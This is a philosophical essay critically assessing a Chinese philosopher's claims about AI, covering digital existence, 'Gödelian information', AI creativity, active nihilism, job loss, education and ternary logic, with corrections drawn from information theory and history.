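An open letter from July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", lends some support to that last possibility. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories evidently think people can choose the speed of AI. But they asked for pacing rather than a stop, and for work on the tools it would require. A request alone doesn't slow development. If governments act on it and development does slow, the second premise fails for the technology Sun cares about most. Until then, the letter counts against the idea that nobody is in charge of the system, but leaves open whether the people in charge can control it.

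### Living two lives at once

Sun explained digital existence to Yitiao through *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who discovers that his home town is a television set. Sun said that people already lived in such a set before AI, because philosophers and priests had invented a single absolute truth for them. Truman walks out, but Sun doubts that natural humans can now do the same. He argues that digital existence has its own logic and truth, and that people who judge it by the rules of the everyday world no longer know what is real.

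This confuses the difficulty of checking whether something is true with a change in what truth means. AI has made checking harder, and someone who sees a forged video of a politician may be unable to tell whether it is genuine. But whether a video is genuine still depends on whether the politician said those words.

Wei and Ma deny that a posthuman era has arrived, either in daily life or in philosophy. On daily life, they argue that every technical age has a dominant family of devices, and that new AI products still depend on the devices of the previous age. They point to the Rabbit R1, a pocket AI device from 2024 that did little more than a phone's voice assistant. On philosophy, they argue that virtual space is for thinking in, not a world to act in, and that machines cannot yet have a mutual relationship with people. For example, companies sell AI versions of dead relatives, but these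 become mechanical when a conversation calls for a white lie or a tactful rescue.

The examples have aged quickly, and a disappointing gadget was a poor measure of AI even at the time. The point about virtual space is better. A person who visits a city in virtual reality still eats and sleeps in the physical world, so digital life depends on embodied life. But people can act online without virtual reality, and transferring the rent or dismissing an employee by email has real effects outside the computer.

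Wei and Ma never mention Sun, and they disagree with him less than their thesis suggests. They accept that humans have already turned from natural subjects into digital ones, and deny only that the process is complete. Sun's double existence doesn't require it to be complete. It hardly requires his third premise either, since people with phones were already living double lives when he still considered AI weak. The third premise may even weaken his conclusion, because if machines surpass people in every respect, he needs a further argument that people will go on living in both ways.

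### What Sun thinks AI cannot take over

Sun's candidate is Gödelian information, which he presented at the seventeenth Fudan philosophy conference, shortly before 2 July 2026. As Sun, Li and Wangxi report, he took the term from the neuroscientist Nicolelis, who contrasts it with Shannon information.

Shannon information is named after the engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948 measured a message by how much uncertainty it removes. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a card's suit carries two, because there are four equally likely suits. The measure does not depend on meaning, so "heads" carries one bit whether the toss decides a football kick-off or an inheritance.

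Sun located Gödelian information, which supposedly cannot be digitized, in continuous, analogue processes and biochemical coupling. He called it information about living experience, and gave art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as examples. When someone tells a dentist which tooth hurts, the words are Shannon information, while the ache itself would be Gödelian. Sun praised the idea as the most favourable defence of natural humans to come from science and technology.

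As science, it faces serious objections. A continuous process is not for that reason beyond digitization. If a signal contains no frequencies above *W*, then 2*W* samples per second are enough to reconstruct it exactly, which is why a compact disc with 44,100 samples per second covers the range of human hearing. Real signals also contain noise, and Shannon showed that a noisy continuous channel carries only a finite number of bits per second:

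*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Brains are noisy. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so the size of each synapse can store about 4.7 bits. Synapse size is only part of what a brain uses, but the result shows how a continuous biological quantity can hold a limited amount of information.

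Gödel's theorem also doesn't support Nicolelis's idea as strongly as the idea's name suggests. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a computable set of axioms, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem is about formal proofs, not tissue. To use it against computers, Nicolelis would have to show that human reasoning escapes this limit, and the inconsistent reasoning people do every day is poor evidence that it does.

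Simulating biochemical coupling is also feasible. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with continuous equations in 1952, and computers now solve them routinely. A simulation can work like a brain without following one brain's exact path. A defender of Nicolelis can correctly reply that tiny rounding errors grow, so a simulated brain would soon diverge from the original. But a slight change in temperature would also make the original brain diverge from the path it would otherwise have taken.

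Part of the idea survives, because a simulated toothache may hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Whether computation can produce experience is an open question, and Sun's phrase "living experience" suggests that experience is what he wants to protect. The claim that computation cannot produce it would be more modest than the one he borrowed, because engineers might digitize everything the brain does without settling the question.

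### Can AI create?

Five months later Sun told Su that generative AI creates. He said he had been wrong to think it could only recombine existing material. He argued that generation brings variation and chance, so in this respect AI is a "living body" (活体) that can surprise us. If unexpected change counts as art, he reasoned, then AI makes art.

Sun's first example was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. According to Sun, the professionals present all thought it was a bad move, it helped the program win, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded that nobody can deny that AI has creativity and intuition. But the professionals were divided, and the European champion Fan Hui soon called the move beautiful. Hinton's conclusion is still reasonable. AlphaGo's developers reported that the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and played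 it anyway because its search favoured it.

Sun says that the move cannot be explained if AI has no consciousness, but the developers explain it without mentioning consciousness. He also suggests that if self-consciousness is feedback on one's own behaviour, then AI has it. That definition would also give a thermostat some self-consciousness, which is a good reason to doubt it.

His other example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that nobody designed, such as the "glider", a shape of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. The game shows that fixed rules can surprise the people who wrote them, but it involves no chance and no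 learning, so it explains little about how generative AI works.

The Game of Life fits poorly with the Fudan position. Sun takes it to show that algorithms might create life, but the Fudan position held that Gödelian information belongs to living things because no algorithm can capture it. He also told Su that text, images and sound have all become digital, leaving a single medium. This implies that finished paintings and books of philosophy can be digitized, although he had named art and philosophy as examples of what cannot be.

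The two positions are compatible if Sun separates the work from the experience of the person who made it. AI can then produce a new and even moving picture, while the painter's memories and feelings remain the painter's own. He says something close to this in the November interview, where he lists emotion, life experience and embodied memory as things AI cannot replace. But art itself then no longer marks the boundary between humans and AI. Sun plans to exhibit pictures by painters and by AI side by side without saying who made them. If visitors can't tell them apart, that will be good evidence that AI can do the work, but it won't show whether AI feels anything.

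Sun admitted to Su that he had not thought the matter through. He also doubted that natural humans, who judge one another through empathy, have any standing to judge something perhaps tens of thousands of times more powerful. That caution is sensible, but it applies to the limits he himself ascribes to AI as much as to anyone else's. At the opening of the exhibition that prompted the interview, he had asked whether anything exists that digits cannot express, and added that if nothing does, the artist's trade is over.

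## How philosophy is supposed to help people prepare

According to the catalogue summary of *The Reasons for an Active Life* (2023), Sun argues that an active life is worth living whether the world is good or bad. This advice doesn't depend on finding something that machines can never do. During the pandemic he gave a talk called "Will this world get better?", and he told Yitiao in about 2024 that the question remained after the pandemic. Many Chinese readers know a nearly identical question that the former official Liang Ji asked his son, the philosopher Liang Shuming, in 1918, days before drowning himself. The son answered that the world was getting better day by day, but on Sun's view people can live actively without believing that.

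### Active nihilism

Nietzsche distinguished two kinds of nihilism in a notebook of 1887. A passive nihilist is too tired to do anything about values that no longer convince anyone, while an active nihilist has outgrown those values and is strong enough to break with them. Suppose a translator has always believed that her work justified her life, and then an AI system takes over the work. She is a passive nihilist if she decides that nothing is worth doing and spends her days on her phone, and an active one if she decides that people invented the idea that work justifies a life and that she can do without it.

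Sun recommends active nihilism as a remedy, so his version is gentler than the one in Nietzsche's notebook. Nietzsche describes active nihilism as strongest when it is violently destructive, and adds that an active nihilist may still lack the strength to set a new goal. Sun's remedy requires that goal too. Liu Senlin (劉森林, 2022), in *酒神精神對虛無主義的克服*, finds the creative side in Nietzsche's Dionysus, the Greek god of wine, who stands for intoxication, creation and a love that has overcome fear. Liu thinks this spirit can defeat passive nihilism but is inadequate against the kind Dostoevsky described, in which people break through basic moral limits. Raskolnikov, who murders a pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* partly to prove himself above ordinary rules, does not lack strength. Sun's remedy has the same problem, because a scientist who edits embryos may also be bold and creative, and active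 nihilism has no rule about where to stop.

Sun also told Yitiao that people's natural powers will keep declining, into what Nietzsche called decadence. His remedy therefore requires strength that he expects to become scarce. This problem remains even if he means strength of mind, which people can build by practice as their bodies weaken, because he worries about their minds as well.

### Letting be and speaking up

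In the 1955 address in which he said that nobody could direct the atomic age, Heidegger recommended *Gelassenheit*, often translated as "releasement" or "letting be". The medieval mystic Meister Eckhart had used the word for giving up one's own will to God. For Heidegger, it meant using technical devices while staying free to put them down at any time. He paired it with openness to a hidden meaning in technology.

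Sun gave Yitiao two reminders that he tries to follow himself. The first is to stay open, which includes tolerating contradictions, because the world is already broken and full of conflict. The second is to relax and "let be", a phrase he said in English, without wanting too much or hurrying. He did not mention Heidegger, but the two reminders are so close to Heidegger's that Sun, who edited him in Chinese, probably had the address in mind. Sun's version is more about mood, and it replaces Heidegger's openness to a hidden meaning with openness to contradiction.

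Sun does not pass Heidegger's test. He admitted to Yitiao that he tells children to stay off their phones but cannot control how much time he spends on his own phone. Relaxing is unlikely to help much when a phone's apps are built to hold attention, and someone in his position may do better with a rule, such as leaving the phone outside the bedroom.

Sun still expects people who practise letting be to act and to keep judging what technology does, so it differs from both resignation and enthusiasm. He called ordinary people mostly onlookers (吃瓜群众, literally "melon-eating crowds") but rejected the idea that they should do nothing. He argues that phones and computers let anyone learn about the latest technology quickly and respond at once. In his view, technology is therefore no longer the business of a few specialists, and every citizen has a responsibility to join the debate about its consequences.

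Being able to comment on something doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Yitiao's interviewer had given a better reason to comment, which is that most people don't drive technology but have to bear its consequences. That gives them a claim to be heard, and everyone a reason to take part in decisions that affect other people. But a debate only changes something if somebody with power listens, and Sun did not say who that would be.

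### When the jobs do not come back

In November 2026 Sun told Su that he did not believe the technology leaders who promise that new jobs will appear, as they did after every earlier industrial revolution. He argued that the replacement of workers is total this time, and more thorough than it was with steam or electricity. Displaced workers used to be able to move to tasks that machines could not do, but they will have no such tasks to move to if machines can do every task.

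Sun's example of the two or three million bank cashiers he says work in China shows why the word "total" matters. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, but the number of tellers kept rising for decades because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller jobs declined later, when online banking reduced the need for branches. Sun expects this kind of decline everywhere, starting with repetitive work and jobs based on calculation, such as accounting and programming.

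Some jobs might remain even if machines could do all human work. People may prefer a human nurse or priest, and a person can still find work that machines do better if the machines are expensive or in use elsewhere. But these jobs might pay too little to live on, in which case Sun's question about who will support people without work would also apply to many workers.

Sun asks how to organize general leisure and who will provide for the unemployed. On the second question, he said that welfare states are already prepared and that he believed "we" were preparing too. He had some reason for that belief, since Yicai had reported earlier that month that China's planning agency had set out measures on AI and employment, including a social safety net. His confidence in welfare states is harder to share, because personal income taxes and social contributions supply about half of tax revenue in the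 average OECD country, and most of that comes from wages. A welfare state can support a minority without work, but if most wages disappeared it would need a different source of money, such as taxes on profits or public ownership of the machines. Sun says that society must redistribute wealth but doesn't choose between such options.

The question about leisure is a good one. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. They were also poor and wanted their jobs back, so people with a secure income might do better. Sun Yao, the painter whose exhibition prompted Su's interview, liked the idea of people doing what they find meaningful, provided society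 first works out how to support artists without sales.

### Designing ideas and pleasures

Sun's case for "designing ideas" begins with art. He told Su that once AI supplies the technique, artists have to compete on ideas. Anyone can make a film with a video generator such as Sora or Seedance, but the film still needs a good story. He therefore criticized Chinese art schools for having third-year students copy pictures. He thinks the humanities matter because they train people to keep asking questions and building new things.

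Sun gave no detailed example of an idea designed for society. Retirement is a useful example from the past. When Germany introduced a state pension in 1889, it helped create a stage of life in which people could stop working without disgrace. If people lived to 130, they might need a similar idea for the decades after 70, perhaps a second education or several careers with long breaks. A philosopher could propose such an idea, but retirement in Germany also came with a law and a pension.

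Ideas may not remain a human speciality either. In the same interview, Sun Yao said that the artistic ideas AI forms may well go beyond human imagination. People would still have to choose which ideas to live by, but they don't need to be more inventive than a machine to do that.

The most convincing of Sun's new pleasures is handicraft. He expects it to revive within five to ten years, because people absorbed in virtual worlds are losing the use of their hands. This pleasure would survive even if AI overtook humans in everything. A potter can enjoy making a bowl that a machine would make better, just as people enjoy running although cars are faster.

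Sun also plans to write about philosophical counselling and therapy, because so many people now have mental problems. Gerd Achenbach opened the first modern practice of this kind in West Germany in 1981. A counsellor might help the translator examine her belief that only work justifies a life, though she would also need medical treatment if she became severely depressed. This is the easiest item on Sun's agenda to start, since it requires no new law.

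### Teaching when machines read and write

In his Fudan lecture, reported in July 2026, Sun argued that the reader and the writer in education have both changed. According to Shanghai Observer, he advised people to hold on to questioning, imagination and premonition, and called art and philosophy humanity's last refuge. A student can now have an AI system read a novel and write the essay about it, but Sun wants the student to keep asking what the novel is about and why it matters. Good questions usually come from having read the book, however, so schools would also have to protect some reading and writing.

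Education researchers were discussing the problem before Sun's lecture. Yu Shengquan and Wang Fancong (余胜泉, 汪凡淙, 2023), in *人工智能教育应用的认知外包陷阱及其跨越*, warned of a "cognitive outsourcing trap", but also argued that people have to outsource some thinking because information is growing far faster than the brain's capacity to handle it. Cheng Siqi and Yu Guoming (程思琪, 喻国明, 2026), in *AI时代人机关系的演化和心智重塑*, argue that AI can strengthen some mental functions and weaken others, depending on how people use it. That is more useful to a teacher than a general warning about shrinking brains, because a student who asks an AI system to criticize a draft gets practice that a student who asks it to write the draft does not.

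Sun's own teaching gave him a reason to expect that there will be fewer teachers. He told Yitiao that he had taught a course on campus for seven or eight years and reached a little over 1,000 students in total. After he put it on the online platform Chaoxing, about 50,000 students enrolled each year, or some 200,000 in four years, and he stopped teaching it. He asked whether society still needs so many teachers.

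The campus course reached about 130 students a year, so the online one reached nearly 400 times as many. This shows that one lecturer can deliver the same lectures to a huge audience at little extra cost. But most of those students might otherwise have taken no such course, so it didn't necessarily replace 400 lecturers. Enrollment also doesn't measure learning. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that only about 3 percent of participants finished Harvard and MIT's open online courses, although the rate is probably higher where students need the credit.

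Lecturing is also only part of a teacher's job. Spending ten minutes a year reading each online student's work would take more than 8,300 hours for 50,000 students, enough for at least four full-time jobs. An AI tutor could do much of that reading, so it supports Sun's argument better than recorded lectures, which predate AI. If students must keep practising questioning, as Sun said in 2026, they also need someone to respond to their questions.

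### From two to three

Sun wants to rebuild thinking as well as schools. At Fudan he called for a ternary system, and Sun, Li and Wangxi's report gives his term as 三元制, roughly a system with three elements. In November he used a term with a different meaning when speaking to Su, 三进制, or base-three numerals, and said he would soon publish an article on it.

Switching from binary to base three does not make anyone more open-minded, because a base is only a way of writing numbers. Five is 101 in binary and 12 in base three (one three and two units), but it is the same number. In *三生万物*, a popular article on mathematics, Wan Jingyou (万精油) calls balanced ternary, which uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, the most beautiful number system. In that system, five is 9 − 3 − 1. Wan also says that any base works in principle, but that binary has an inherent advantage in electronic circuits.

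Three-valued logic, by contrast, changes the answers that a statement can receive, as Sun's "I don't know" does. Two bits are enough to represent either a base-three digit or such an answer. For the answers, let the first bit record whether there is a reason to say yes, and the second whether there is a reason to say no:

| Two bits | As a base-three digit | As an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | I don't know |
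| 01 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 11 | not used | Both yes and no |

The machine stores the base-three number 12 as 01 10. It stores Sun's dilemma about gene editing as 11, because he sees a reason on each side. In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with the four values that two bits can represent, for computers that receive conflicting information. Belnap's logic suits Sun's openness to contradiction better than a third value does.

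Sun may care less about hardware than about the habit of forcing people to choose between two options. That is a reasonable complaint, and the people who design forms, surveys and software could act on it now, without a ternary civilization, by adding another option.

### The individual and the family

Zhang Xianglong, the other Heidegger scholar in Wang and Wang's comparison, drew on Heidegger and Confucius to develop a philosophy of family (家哲学). Zhang divides modern society into the individual, the family and the collective, and treats the family as the most basic. Parents' love for a child and the child's love for its parents belong together, in a cycle of generations that Zhang considers the true foundation of time. Wang and Wang infer that this indirectly criticizes Sun's individualism, though Zhang did not address it to Sun as a reply.

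Sun worries that people who live very long will be bored, and he offers them ideas, art and counselling. Someone following Zhang's approach would first ask whom they will live with and who will look after them. A grandmother who spends her afternoons with a grandchild, for example, may not need what Sun offers.

Sun can reply that his philosophy of existence already includes other people, and that many people have no family or need to get away from the one they have. The conflict between family and freedom is old in China. At a meeting described in the Berggruen Institute's *International Conference on Philosophy of Family as a New Subfield*, Sun Xiangchen traced modern ideas that set the two against each other, including the campaign against filial piety. Families also cannot make up for lost income if all their members lose their jobs together. Zhang still identifies a gap, because most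 of what Sun proposes is for a person alone with too much time.

### Preparing for what cannot be stopped

Zhang also advocated an institution, a protected zone for Confucian life. Sun has his institute at Zhejiang University and the art space in Shanghai, but no comparable plan for leisure or redistribution. It would be unfair to expect a budget from a philosopher, but he could help people choose between policies that rest on different ideas of a good life. For example, a basic income is based on the view that paid work is optional, and a job guarantee on the view that people need it. Sun's fear of boredom suggests that money alone would not be enough, but he has not said which policy he prefers.

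Preparation can make sense even if AI is bound to surpass humans. People who cannot stop a typhoon can still strengthen their roofs. Similarly, AI could overtake everyone at everything without settling whether the unemployed have an income or whether children learn to read. Preparing would be pointless only if being surpassed also settled those questions, or if it meant the annihilation that Sun warned of in about 2024.

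His agenda therefore conflicts with a strict version of technological rule. To redistribute wealth, a government has to take some from the companies that own the machines, which it can do only if politics still determines some of how people live. A government that can tax those companies can probably also regulate what they build.
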